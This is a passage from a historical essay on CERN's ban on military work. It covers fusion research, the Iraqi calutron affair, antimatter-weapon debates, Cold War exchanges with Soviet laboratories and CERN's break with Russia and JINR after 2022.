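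Inertial confinement, which physicists developed after 1960, is much closer to a bomb. Lasers or particle beams strike a small pellet of fuel from all sides and crush it to many times the density of lead, so that it burns within a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. A hydrogen bomb also crushes its fuel, and measurements of matter under such compression help weapons designers check their calculations, so governments kept this work secret. Both methods use deuterium and tritium and release the same 14 MeV neutron, so secrecy depended on whether an experiment reproduced the conditions inside a weapon, not on the reaction or its energy.

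In the 1970s, two senior CERN staff, Kjell Johnsen and Cornelis Zilverschoon, thought that beams of heavy ions could compress the fuel in inertial confinement fusion. In 1977 they joined a Euratom study group on the method, which governments had still only partly declassified. The study was about energy, so it was compatible with CERN's exclusion of military work, which depends on the purpose of the work. But it brought CERN's expertise into a field whose results weapons designers could use.

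### The critics of 1984 and after

According to Hof, *La Quadrature du Cern* (Grinevald, Gsponer, Hanouz and Lehmann, 1984) argued that CERN's convention was flexible enough to admit applied as well as basic research. Its examples were experiments on inertial confinement, superconducting magnets and radiofrequency techniques that might become components of fusion reactors. These examples show that CERN's work had uses outside particle physics, but most of those uses are civilian, and only inertial confinement is closely connected with weapons.

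The critics also had non-military objections. Archives contestataires describes how Lucile Hanouz fought the official approval of CERN's next collider by legal means in 1983 and 1984. *Où va la spirale des hautes énergies du CERN* (Moins!, 2025) continues the argument about scale, attacking the planned Future Circular Collider as one more candidate for a graveyard of great material projects.

In 1979 Gsponer was working on an experiment called NA10 when an Iraqi engineer came to ask a colleague how its large magnet was built. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium with calutrons, the machines that supplied uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A calutron sends uranium ions through a magnetic field, which curves their path. For ions of equal charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass. If a uranium-235 ion follows a semicircle with a radius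 of one metre, a uranium-238 ion follows one with a radius 6.4 millimetres larger and lands about 13 millimetres further away, where a separate container can collect it.

The engineer had come on behalf of Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had done experiments at CERN in the 1970s while at Imperial College London and later led Iraq's bomb programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found calutrons in Iraq. When a Geneva newspaper published Gsponer's story in 1995, under headlines that called the city the cradle of the Iraqi bomb, CERN protested. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, then Director-General, cited the convention. He also pointed out that, by the newspaper's own account, the engineer had learned nothing beyond the open literature, and that Iraq had chosen a different magnet design. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, added that the NA10 magnet had no iron core and was of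 no conceivable interest for a calutron.

Erkman and colleagues reprint these letters, but their collection is an argument for Gsponer's side of the dispute. The discovery of the calutrons makes his guess about the visitor's purpose plausible, but it does not show that the magnet helped. A more damaging claim comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said in 1999 that Jafar had brought CERN's magnet-design software back to Iraq in 1974. Former colleagues and weapons inspectors have challenged Hamza's reliability, and by his own account the software was originally American.

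Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni raised a second alarm in 1986, the year physicists at CERN first trapped antiprotons, holding them for a few minutes. When antimatter meets ordinary matter, both vanish and all their mass becomes energy. Gsponer and Hurni suggested that a tiny amount of antimatter could set off a hydrogen bomb without a fission explosion. One estimate at the time put the amount at a microgram. A microgram of antimatter meeting a microgram of matter would release about 180 million joules in a very small space, as much energy as 43 kilograms of TNT.

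In April 1987 Marek Thee of the peace research institute in Oslo asked 29 physicists about military uses of antimatter. *Antimatter Technology for Military Purposes* (Thee, 1988) printed the 22 replies. Frank von Hippel of Princeton considered antimatter weapons unfeasible in the foreseeable future. Klaus Gottstein, in Munich, calculated that even CERN's new facility produced a million times too little antimatter. Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, wrote that a little plutonium would ignite the fuel far more easily. He added that moving antiprotons from CERN to an American military project was imaginable "technically, but not politically". The Finnish chemist Jorma Miettinen found the article under discussion scientifically sound but thought any military use was 30 to 50 years away. He also objected to the suggestion that Americans could use such an open laboratory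 as cover.

Not everybody was so confident. One anonymous physicist had begun to take the idea of an antimatter trigger seriously after talking to Gsponer. Philip Smith, in the Netherlands, thought antimatter weapons were science fiction but wanted CERN to refuse antimatter to any laboratory that would not promise to keep it out of weapons work. He reasoned that if the idea was absurd, the ban would do no harm. Nearly four decades later there are no antimatter weapons, so the sceptics were right about the near future. Gottstein's and Garwin's technical arguments were stronger than the appeal to CERN's openness, because weapons laboratories can read what CERN publishes.

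### Trained people and open research

Steinberger ended his 1995 letter by asking whether the West should refuse to teach foreign students because some might later work for their armies. In asking this, he conceded that scientific training could itself help a foreign military, a point the argument about magnets had obscured. Jafar's experience of accelerators, experiments and large teams was worth more to Iraq than any drawing of NA10, and CERN had helped him gain it by letting him do ordinary particle physics.

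Such experience is also hard to take away. Under a 1991 Security Council resolution, inspectors systematically destroyed Iraq's nuclear equipment, but Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the country kept a formidable amount of know-how. The inspectors knew this. In 1996 Gsponer asked Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's team, to pass Jafar a list of technical questions about the calutrons. Zifferero refused, saying that most of them could give Iraqi engineers new ideas if they ever started again.

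Western governments drew on particle physicists too. In 1950, when Rabi heard that Lawrence was putting his Berkeley laboratory to work on the hydrogen bomb, he said, "It is certainly good to see the first team back in." Jason, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, is a more striking case because its members' own research was so remote from war. In June 1972 protesters in Paris forced one member, Murray Gell-Mann, to leave the Collège de France before he could lecture on quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons. Science for the People's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* reproduces a protest text with a list of members as of 1970. The list includes George Zweig, who had independently proposed quarks in a paper he wrote at CERN in 1964. The text is a polemic, and being listed does not show what a person worked on. But the subjects it attributes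 to Jason include military lasers and the electronic battlefield, which require skilled physicists but not research on quarks.

Fundamental research can also lead to weapons. In a 1952 statement to a commission on immigration, Alan Waterman traced radar and the atomic bomb to discoveries abroad and attributed some of the most vital American weapons to "open, unclassified fundamental scientific research". He had reason to stress what the United States owed to foreigners, but he was plainly right about the bomb. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said in 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Five years later, chemists in Berlin doing fundamental research discovered fission, and they published it openly. The United States used two atomic bombs within seven years of the discovery. Nothing that physicists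 have found at high energies has led to anything comparable, but CERN's founders could not have known that when they chose the subject.

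## How CERN exchanged people and equipment with Soviet laboratories

The Soviet Union never joined CERN, but Soviet laboratories exchanged physicists with CERN in Geneva under agreements that left each laboratory answerable to its own governments. Soviet officials settled on this arrangement in 1955, after CERN turned down an informal approach about membership.

### Two laboratories instead of one

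In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The large Soviet delegation included nuclear physicists who had until recently worked in strict secrecy. According to a Soviet official's memoir that Hof and colleagues cite, the delegation informally proposed joining CERN, and CERN's scientists said no. In principle the Soviet Union could have joined, because the founders had left the word "Europe" out of the terms of membership. CERN officially said it would admit nobody for at least two years, until it was properly established. But French and Yugoslav physicists had meanwhile invited Poland to consider joining, and Soviet officials suspected an attempt to divide the Eastern bloc.

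When Boris Vannikov proposed a separate socialist institute that November, he also argued against any further attempt to join CERN. He warned that the socialist states could help pay for CERN's machines and still lose access to them in the event of "possible complications". Hof and colleagues take this phrase as a hint that Switzerland might not stay neutral. An institute on Soviet soil would remove that risk.

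Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, give the scientists more of the credit. They write that members of the Geneva delegation heard about CERN and proposed that their own government create a counterpart. Nuclear physicists had influence because they had given the state its bomb, and they used that influence to press for foreign contacts. The two accounts are compatible, since Vannikov's ministry was responsible for atomic weapons and needed the same physicists.

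JINR took over an existing site at Dubna. Construction had begun there in 1946, in such secrecy that local people did not know for several years what was being built, according to a recollection published by JINR (2026). By 1955 the site had a working 680 MeV accelerator and a nearly complete 10 GeV machine. The government declassified both. JINR's first director, Dmitry Blokhintsev, had supervised a laboratory in the Soviet bomb project and then built the country's first nuclear power station. Several of CERN's founders had also worked in national atomic programmes before moving to open research.

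In January 1956 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to invite twelve countries to help set up the institute, but India and Yugoslavia sent nobody. The letters to the ruling communist parties warned about American influence over CERN, except the one to Yugoslavia, which was a CERN member. All the letters promised that a separate institute would not mean isolation, since a powerful accelerator would give the socialist countries a secure basis for working with the West. At the founding meeting in March, delegates voted to keep "Eastern" out of the name and suggested "International", but the Central Committee chose "Joint". According to Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, the Soviet Union paid 47% of the budget, China 20% and the smaller members between 1% and 7% each.

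The Soviet Union would have had one vote among many at CERN, whereas it provided the site and almost half the money at Dubna. CERN's members did not have to let the Soviet Union vote on their budget or choice of experiments. Either side could also stop the exchange without breaking up a laboratory.

### The first visits

The first exchange was with France. In February 1956, before JINR had opened, Irène Joliot-Curie asked if a member of her Paris laboratory could work at Dubna. Soviet officials agreed at every level, and the visitor spent a year there, paid by the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Her husband Frédéric had been among the first foreigners to work at Dubna, while it was still under military control. Both were close to the French Communist Party, and France had dismissed him as head of its atomic energy programme in 1950 after he declared that communist scientists would never help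 a war against the Soviet Union. This first exchange therefore owed more to political sympathy than to neutrality.

According to William Owen Lock's *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (1975), Marian Danysz, a Polish physicist and one of JINR's first vice-directors, suggested an exchange during a visit to Geneva in late 1957. Lock, a British physicist, later oversaw the exchanges at CERN, so he knew them well and had reason to think well of them. Little happened until Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR raised the idea again in February 1959. According to CERN's archives, Cornelis Bakker, its Director-General, replied a month later that he was strongly in favour. He consulted the member states and reported to the Council that December. Hof and colleagues attribute the delay to CERN's wish to finish its proton synchrotron first.

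Meanwhile, the two laboratories were friendly rivals. A visiting Soviet physicist gave John Adams, who was building the synchrotron, a bottle of Stolichnaya vodka to drink when CERN broke Dubna's energy record. On 24 November 1959 the machine reached 24 GeV. According to JINR, Adams sent the empty bottle back to the Soviet Union with a photograph of the proton beam sealed inside.

In June 1960 Adams, by then acting head of CERN, wrote to Blokhintsev that the Swiss government would grant visas. JINR's first three visitors arrived in July to work at the accelerators and on theory. Lock reports that two physicists and an accelerator expert from CERN reached Dubna seven months later. Hof and colleagues mention only two CERN researchers, who stayed for six months. However, they place this visit after a call for applicants in August 1961, so it may have been a second round. Later visitors from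 CERN took their families and needed basic Russian.

In June 1967, at Bogolubov's suggestion, 35 laboratory directors and senior scientists from CERN, JINR and their member countries met in Riga to describe the machines they hoped to build. CERN and JINR then organised joint summer schools. They held the first in Finland, which had close links with both laboratories but belonged to neither, according to Europhysics News (1988).

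### Equipment for accelerator time

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an accelerator near Serpukhov with more than twice the energy of CERN's. Victor Weisskopf, then Director-General of CERN, first discussed a collaboration with Anatoly Logunov, the director at Serpukhov, during a trip on the Volga in the summer of 1964. CERN's physicists wanted to work at the higher energy, and the Soviets wanted instruments. When Logunov's deputy, Roman Sulyaev, visited Geneva in January 1965, he was particularly interested in a radiofrequency separator that CERN had just started using.

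A separator removes unwanted particles that magnets leave in a beam. Protons that strike a target produce mainly pions, along with a few heavier particles such as kaons. Magnets can select particles of the same momentum, but a physicist who wants to study kaons still has a beam full of pions. At equal momentum, a kaon is very slightly slower than a pion. At 36 GeV/c, the highest momentum the separator had to handle, a kaon falls about nine millimetres behind over 100 metres. The separator uses this delay. A cavity filled with high-frequency radio waves pushes all the particles sideways. Further along, they enter a second cavity, where the late kaons meet the wave at a different point in its cycle. Engineers set the timing so that the second push cancels the first for the pions, which run into a metal block. The kaons keep some of their sideways motion and miss the block.

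CERN made the July 1967 agreement with the Soviet State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy. CERN would design, build, test and install a separator and a fast ejection system, whose magnets direct protons out of the ring on to an external target. In return, its physicists could do experiments at the Soviet accelerator and take home film from bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible tracks. Joint teams would do both kinds of work. A committee of six scientists from each side supervised the programme.

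Building the equipment CERN had promised took until 1971, with Soviet engineers and technicians helping in Geneva. CERN then sent the equipment east, mostly by road, and many of its engineers followed. At one stage about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, were living at Protvino. The ejection system was ready in February 1972, and the complete beam first ran in May and June. By then Serpukhov was no longer the most energetic accelerator in the world, because Fermilab had reached 200 GeV on 1 March.

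The joint experiments had not waited. Equipment for the first one left Geneva in July 1968, and a CERN group under Alan Wetherell and a Serpukhov group under Yuri Prokoshkin worked on it for about a year. The aim was to measure total cross-sections. A total cross-section, σ, is the effective area that a proton presents to an incoming particle, and so a measure of how likely the two are to interact. Physicists can measure it by sending N₀ particles through a tube of liquid hydrogen and counting the number N that come out undisturbed:

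N = N₀e^(−nσL)

Here n is the number of protons per cubic centimetre, about 4.2 × 10²² in liquid hydrogen, and L is the length of the tube in centimetres. If the cross-section σ is 2 × 10⁻²⁶ square centimetres and the tube is three metres long, 22.3% of the particles interact. If σ is 5% larger, 23.2% interact. Such a small change is easy to miss without very good detectors, which CERN had experience building.

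The joint team at Serpukhov found that total cross-sections started to rise at high energies, where many physicists had expected them to level off. According to CERN Courier, the discovery became known as the "Serpukhov effect", and measurements at higher energies at CERN and Fermilab confirmed it for all hadrons, the particles that interact through the strong nuclear force. Neither side could have done this as well alone in the late 1960s, because the Soviets had the beam and CERN brought much of the apparatus. Under the French agreement, France built Serpukhov a large bubble chamber, Mirabelle, which took more than three million pictures.

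### The protocol of 1975

CERN's bargaining position improved in the 1970s. It had opened a new collider in 1971 and was building the Super Proton Synchrotron, a 400 GeV machine on which Soviet physicists wanted to work. Those from JINR could do so without much difficulty. Four of them joined experiments at the collider as individuals, and some then helped propose an experiment for the new synchrotron, which both laboratories approved. Lock supposes that this required no formal agreement because CERN and JINR were both international organisations. Teams from Serpukhov needed a formal agreement because they belonged to a Soviet state body.

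CERN and the State Committee signed a protocol to the 1967 agreement on 10 July 1975. At the signing, CERN's Director-General, Willibald Jentschke, said that cooperation was like vodka, a taste that becomes a habit. The protocol provided for joint experiments at CERN's accelerators as well as at Soviet institutes, but it limited Soviet teams to one joint electronics experiment at CERN at a time. CERN had made economic concessions in 1967 to get into Serpukhov, but its managers now asked the Soviets for money and equipment, which the Soviets were willing to provide.

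According to Lock's figures, about 50 Soviet scientists came to CERN each year between 1968 and 1975, while about 90 from CERN and its member states went to the Soviet Union. Visas and travel for these exchanges had become routine.

### Why the American exchange was slower

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a general agreement on cultural and scientific exchange in 1958, and a 1959 memorandum provided for visits between nuclear scientists. Both governments insisted on receiving specialists, equipment and information equivalent to what they sent, so officials had to find a match for every visit before it could take place. Many American laboratories also had classified areas, which made Soviet visitors harder to accommodate. Vladimir Veksler, who had invented the principle behind Dubna's first accelerator, joked that "diplomatic physics" now existed alongside experimental and theoretical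 physics.

In 1966 and 1967 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, proposed joint experiments at Serpukhov on terms much like CERN's, but the talks stalled. The first long American stay at Serpukhov that Hof and colleagues could document was in 1970, when six physicists spent six months there. Under an agreement of 30 November 1970, each country would send seven scientists and some equipment to the other's accelerator. Physicists from the University of Illinois had separately gained access by joining the second CERN–Serpukhov experiment, whose equipment left Geneva in July 1969.

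Reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviets lost interest in the Americans partly because the Europeans had made a good offer, and before Fermilab the United States had no accelerator comparable to Serpukhov's. Once the Americans were building one, the Soviets had a reason to sign. CERN became more demanding in 1975, and the exchange survived. Strict accounting probably does the most harm at the beginning, when neither side knows what the other's contribution is worth.

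The classified areas are better evidence that separation from weapons work makes cooperation easier. Hof and colleagues do not mention CERN's military exclusion in their account of the negotiations, and nobody they quote appeals to it. But CERN did no secret work, so a visitor from Dubna could use its accelerators without going near anything classified. The American government achieved the same without a treaty at Fermilab, which it intended as a place for exchanges with the Soviets. The Soviet Union had to declassify Dubna before foreigners could work there freely. In all three cases, a visiting physicist needed the site to be open, and a founding rule is one way to keep it open.

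### A shipment to Serpukhov

CERN's equipment still had to pass through CoCom's export controls, whose main aim was to stop Soviet engineers from reverse-engineering Western goods. Switzerland had accepted some of these rules in 1951 but interpreted them generously. Its officials let CERN declare for itself what it was sending.

CERN sorted the equipment for Serpukhov by origin. Switzerland alone decided whether items made by CERN or Swiss firms could be exported. Some foreign components had entered Switzerland without conditions, but others could be re-exported only with permission from the government that had approved their original export. CERN therefore asked several of its member states and the US Department of Commerce for permission. The Europeans agreed, and Hof and colleagues found no sign of resistance in the German and French files. The Americans refused to release a laser and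 some similar equipment. After much paperwork, CERN and Serpukhov decided that the Soviet side would provide everything for the second part of the experiment. CERN packed the remaining equipment in June 1968.

For a shipment to Dubna in 1970, CERN argued that foreign parts made up only a small share of the total value, because most of the cost was its own development and assembly. A Swiss industry representative agreed that an export licence should be readily available. By this reasoning, a foreign component worth 10,000 francs could block the export of a simple instrument but not of one on which CERN had spent a million, even though the price of the rest of the instrument does not affect whether an army could use the component.

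CoCom's main concern was know-how, and the 1967 agreement openly provided for its transfer. Soviet specialists helped build and test the separator in Geneva because they would have to run it at home. In January 1970 Bernard Gregory, Weisskopf's successor, told Logunov that their presence was crucial for this reason. Officials who checked lists of components could not control what these engineers learned. Radar also depends on high-frequency radio power, so some of what they learned may have been useful outside physics, but there is no evidence that anybody used it that way.

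Computers caused more trouble than the laser. Panoutsopoulos reports in *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* that computers from the British manufacturer ICL led to serious friction between the United States and Britain, involving both the CIA and CoCom. A fast computer, like an AI chip today, can do almost any calculation its owner wants, whereas a separator is of little use without an accelerator.

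### What each side gained

The exchange gave CERN's physicists access to higher energies several years before CERN had a comparable machine. In 1965 Bryan Montague, who led the separator project, argued that Serpukhov could take CERN into the energy range of the next American accelerator before the Americans had finished it. Lock adds that building the ejection system was valuable practice for CERN's own 400 GeV programme. But in 1967 Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, called the venture political rather than scientific and thought a large sum would be hard to justify if the return in physics was doubtful. Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, who ran the exchange in the early 1970s, considered its diplomatic side at least as valuable as its results.

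Prestige was part of that diplomatic value. CERN and Serpukhov at first moved the equipment discreetly, until they noticed how good the publicity was. A giant Soviet cargo plane drew attention when it landed at Geneva to collect a load, and CERN Courier put it on the cover in April 1970. CERN could use such pictures to prove its independence from Washington, and the Soviet government could use them to show that Western physicists were travelling east to use a better machine. Soviet officials also had a practical motive. When the Academy of Sciences applied to join the international physicists' union in 1956, Vladimir Kirillin, head of the party's science department, argued that such contacts could provide broad information about foreign achievements.

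The exchange also gave each party leverage over its own allies and rivals. France used it to show that it could deal with Moscow without American permission. In 1970 Philip Handler, the president of the American National Academy of Sciences, tried to arrange joint planning of future accelerators with the Soviets alone. Hof and colleagues write that he was annoyed that the Soviets had been meeting the Europeans every year without the Americans, and that Americans were first invited in 1971. Lock and Europhysics News both date American participation to 1969, so Handler's complaint may have been out of date. Mstislav Keldysh, his Soviet counterpart, rejected a purely bilateral group; the Soviets had more to gain from working with both the Europeans and the Americans.

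### CERN as a listening post

American officials wanted to use scientific exchange for intelligence. The State Department's May 1950 report *Science and Foreign Relations*, written by a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, had a classified appendix on the subject, which Krige quotes in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*. The appendix named the Soviet Union as the "prime target" but also covered other countries, whose discoveries might help the United States or reach the Soviets. It recommended that qualified American scientists collect information informally by openly discussing methods and results with foreign colleagues, at occasions such as meetings of UNESCO and the international scientific unions.

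Rabi, a member of the panel, proposed a European laboratory a month after the State Department released the public part of the report. Krige concludes from this, in Physics Today, that CERN "could serve as a useful base for informal scientific intelligence gathering", though he admits that this may sound "excessively conspiratorial". The panel's advice and Rabi's membership are documented, but there is no documentation that anybody planned CERN for intelligence gathering or used it that way. Krige does not name an agent who worked there or a report that came from it, and the passages he quotes from the appendix do not mention a European laboratory, which did not yet exist.

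Other evidence makes his inference plausible without confirming it. The CIA was following Soviet accelerators, and in August 1955 one of its bulletins predicted that the Soviet Union would soon be pre-eminent in high-energy physics. In the late 1950s the agency ran a programme called REDSKIN, which recruited travellers to the Soviet Union, including scientists. Silva Neto and Kojevnikov report that the 1958 exchange agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was also used to gather intelligence. It would be surprising if neither side had taken an interest in Geneva.

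Distillations' *Spying in Plain Sight* (2020), an essay adapted from a book by the historian Audra Wolfe, judges that the State Department's science attachés "failed spectacularly" as collectors of intelligence, and that the CIA did no better by questioning scientists after their trips. One obstacle was American anti-communism, which led the government to investigate its scientists for talking to communists even though it wanted them to do so. In 1954 two FBI agents questioned the attaché in Paris, Jeffries Wyman, about a meeting with J. Robert Oppenheimer and a suspected Soviet informer, although meeting visiting American scientists was part of his job. In 1950 the United States had at first refused Goldschmidt-Clermont entry because it suspected he was a communist.

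Intelligence gathering was also compatible with the purpose of the exchange. Krige describes an earlier American programme that supplied radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories. Recipients had to report every six months, publish if they could, and admit qualified scientists of any nationality, so that visiting colleagues could notice misuse. The CERN exchange had no such rules, but the effect was similar. A Soviet physicist who spent six months at CERN's accelerators could tell his government whether anybody there was working on weapons. Rival states have reason to want such observation because they cannot rely on each other's promises. The visitor could also bring home useful techniques, since any access that let him look for weapons work also let him learn.

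### Whether exchange eased the conflict

Lock writes that many friendships came out of the work and that some people would rate them as highly as the scientific results. Advocates of scientific exchange often hope that it will also improve relations between governments, but the effect of these friendships on governments is much harder to find.

The exchange faced its hardest test early, when Soviet troops and their allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, a month after the first equipment had left for Serpukhov. The invasion raised doubts in the West about continuing, but the experiment went ahead, and in September scientists from CERN and the Eastern laboratories held their second planning seminar in Austria. The following April Léon van Hove, CERN's leading theorist, told American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the collaboration. The exchange was evidently robust.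 But the invaders and Czechoslovakia had all been members of JINR for twelve years, and sharing a laboratory had not prevented the invasion.

Scientific exchange mostly followed diplomacy, whereas one would expect it to come first at least sometimes if it had softened the conflict. Soviet physicists were almost completely cut off from the West in Stalin's last years and began to travel after his death, once the leadership had decided on peaceful coexistence. France's agreement for Serpukhov was part of de Gaulle's opening to Moscow. In 1974 CERN's managers put off renewing their own agreement until they knew the outcome of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which they noted in an internal report would affect how much contact with the East their governments would permit. The CERN agreement of 1967 is a partial exception, since it came well before the main détente between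 Washington and Moscow. When the Serpukhov equipment went into service in June 1972, the chairman of the Soviet State Committee compared its political importance with that of President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union, a flattering comparison that he had an interest in making.

The conference ended in August 1975 with the Helsinki Final Act, in which the Soviet Union also accepted commitments on human rights. Yuri Orlov, a Soviet accelerator physicist, founded a group in Moscow to monitor Soviet compliance. The authorities arrested him in 1977 and sentenced him the next year to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Some of CERN's staff questioned whether the exchanges should continue. They were asking CERN to make cooperation depend on how a partner treated its scientists, which neither the convention nor the agreements required. CERN continued the exchanges and in 1983, while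 Orlov was still in the camp, extended them to five more Soviet institutes.

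## The break with Russia and the exception for Dubna

CERN's cooperation with Soviet laboratories continued for almost 33 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and ended because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, several hundred of them from JINR. Russia was also an Observer at the CERN Council because it had helped build the Large Hadron Collider, as CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022) notes. As an Associate Member State since 2016, Ukraine had a delegate at the Council but no vote.

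### From suspension to expiry

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, the Council condemned the invasion, suspended Russia's Observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly supported the war. It also endorsed the management's suspension of all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, and withdrew CERN's scientists from scientific committees there. Newcomers from institutes in either country could not get a contract of association, which visiting researchers need to work at CERN, but physicists who already had one could carry on.

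A separate resolution that day applied most of these measures to JINR. The Council suspended the Observer status that CERN and JINR held at each other's governing bodies. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate, writes in ZN.UA's *False Neutrality Of Russian Science* that he proposed adding JINR to the list.

CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus run for five years and renew for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end. On 16 June, the CERN Council declared in *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when the current term ran out. It declared the same about Belarus, and said in both cases that it might decide otherwise as the war developed.

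Physicists meanwhile argued over whose names should appear on CERN's papers. Grynyov recounts that by late summer the heads of the large experiments had told Ukrainians they could either sign papers alongside Russian institutes that supported the war or stop signing. The Ukrainians proposed removing those institutes' names instead, and in early 2023 the collaborations voted to do so.

The final decision on Russia and Belarus came on 15 December 2023. CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) gives 27 June 2024 as the end date for the agreement with Belarus and 30 November 2024 for the one with Russia. The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a republished investigation by the outlet T-invariant, cites a press report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained on Russia. Ending an agreement takes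 two-thirds of all 23 member states, or 16 votes, so if that report is right, the decision on Russia passed with at most one vote to spare.

No outside body ordered CERN to break with Russia. The Council gave the invasion itself as its reason for ending the agreements, though CERN's management did comply with sanctions adopted by individual states and the European Union. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* mentions a United Nations resolution of March 2022 in its account of CERN's measures, but that General Assembly resolution imposed no sanctions, and Russia can veto sanctions in the Security Council.

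Estimates of how many people lost access vary. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* put the number at over 400 in the summer of 2024. According to Swissinfo, CERN's head of press relations later gave a figure of about 500 scientists at Russian laboratories and a dozen from Belarus, very few of whom lived in Geneva. Access depended on a scientist's employer, and CERN (2023) stated that it would continue to work with Russians and Belarusians who had other affiliations. About 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades.

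### The vote on Dubna

JINR had its own 2010 agreement with CERN, which was due to renew automatically on 27 January 2025. In June 2022 the Council promised only to review it in good time. Two years later the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council*, 2024).

According to Meduza, 13 states voted to end CERN's agreement with JINR, three fewer than required, and an earlier attempt in March 2024 had failed in the same way when Germany abstained. Swissinfo found that only Hungary had clearly opposed termination. If both reports are correct, nine states abstained or did not vote. Most members therefore wanted to break with JINR, but the agreement continued because it renews automatically unless the members end it. If each renewal had required approval from two-thirds of the members, the same votes would have ended the agreement.

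Several members also had ties to Dubna that they did not have to Russia's national institutes. Hryn'ova notes that JINR lists Germany, Hungary, Italy and Serbia as associate members, while Bulgaria and Romania are full members, and all six belong to CERN. This may explain some of the abstentions, although only a few individual votes are known.

The remaining cooperation is narrow. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* states that JINR still takes part in CERN's activities and that the measures of March 2022 remain in place. Existing projects can continue, but JINR cannot join new ones or send anybody who was not already involved. In September 2024 TASS, citing a report in Nature, said about 270 people could continue. In November 2025 Hryn'ova found 244 people in CERN's database with access to the site, including family members, and another 80 with access to its computers. Since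 JINR cannot replace those who retire or leave, the group will shrink even without another Council vote.

The agreement now runs until January 2030, and CERN would have to give notice by late July 2029 to stop it from renewing again. The CERN Council's most recent published record, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), covers a June 2026 meeting and contains no decision on Russia or JINR.

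### The military exclusion in the resolutions of 2022

The June 2022 resolutions on Russia and JINR both begin by recalling CERN's founding purpose and quoting the military exclusion in Article II.1. The Council then declared that aggression by one country against another runs against CERN's values. It did not claim that either partner had drawn CERN into military work. It based its power over the agreements on Article VIII, which allows CERN to cooperate with outside institutions and therefore also to stop cooperating with them. The Council therefore did not need the military exclusion as a legal basis, and it did not explain what the clause added.

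Read literally, the clause gives the decision little support, because it restricts only what CERN does. A measurement of the Higgs boson is not work for military requirements just because one of its 3,000 authors works for an institute that belongs to a state at war. CERN has never barred nuclear-armed states from membership. Hryn'ova's own review of JINR's research plans finds that JINR's partners include the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore, apparently because all three take part in projects at CERN. If the clause ruled out partners that also serve an army, CERN would have to exclude the American laboratories too, as well as any Ukrainian institute that helps to defend Ukraine, since Article II.1 does not distinguish an aggressor's weapons from a defender's.

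A defender of the Council can point out that CERN is to have "no concern with" military work, which is broader than a ban on doing it. If CERN knew that a partner was passing its detector designs to a missile factory, it could hardly claim to have no concern with the missiles. On this reading, the clause would justify excluding JINR in peacetime as well as in war, but only if there were evidence of such transfers. The war would matter indirectly, because a government at war is more likely to demand help from the institutes it pays for. The Council may have had this in mind when it noted in the JINR resolution that Russia provides most of the institute's money.

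The Council more likely cited the exclusion as a statement of CERN's character. CERN's *Solidarity with Ukraine* likewise says that aggression and war "run counter to everything that the Organization stands for". But an appeal to character is harder to apply than a rule. Both resolutions also call scientific collaboration across borders "a driver for peace", which is the chief argument of the physicists who opposed the break. The Council quoted the same clause in both cases, but announced a termination for Russia and only a review for JINR.

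### The evidence about Dubna's arms makers

Hryn'ova has assembled the fullest case that JINR helps Russia's arms industry. She is a Ukrainian physicist who works for the French research agency CNRS on ATLAS, one of CERN's largest experiments, and she has publicly argued for ending the cooperation.

Hryn'ova's evidence is strongest on training. JINR's management helped to found Dubna State University in 1994, and JINR scientists teach there. According to 2009 figures, JINR took 30% of the university's graduates each year and Raduga, the cruise missile bureau, took 10%. She puts the share going to military enterprises at over 30%, but her total includes the Tensor plant, which began by supplying equipment to nuclear power stations, and a company that makes radiation monitors. The clearest case is an electronics course at another institute's Dubna campus, where JINR scientists trained specialists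 for both JINR and Raduga from 1999 to 2015. In 2023 Dubna State University also started training 30 engineers a year for a drone factory in the town. That programme is relevant to the present war, but it belongs to the university, not JINR.

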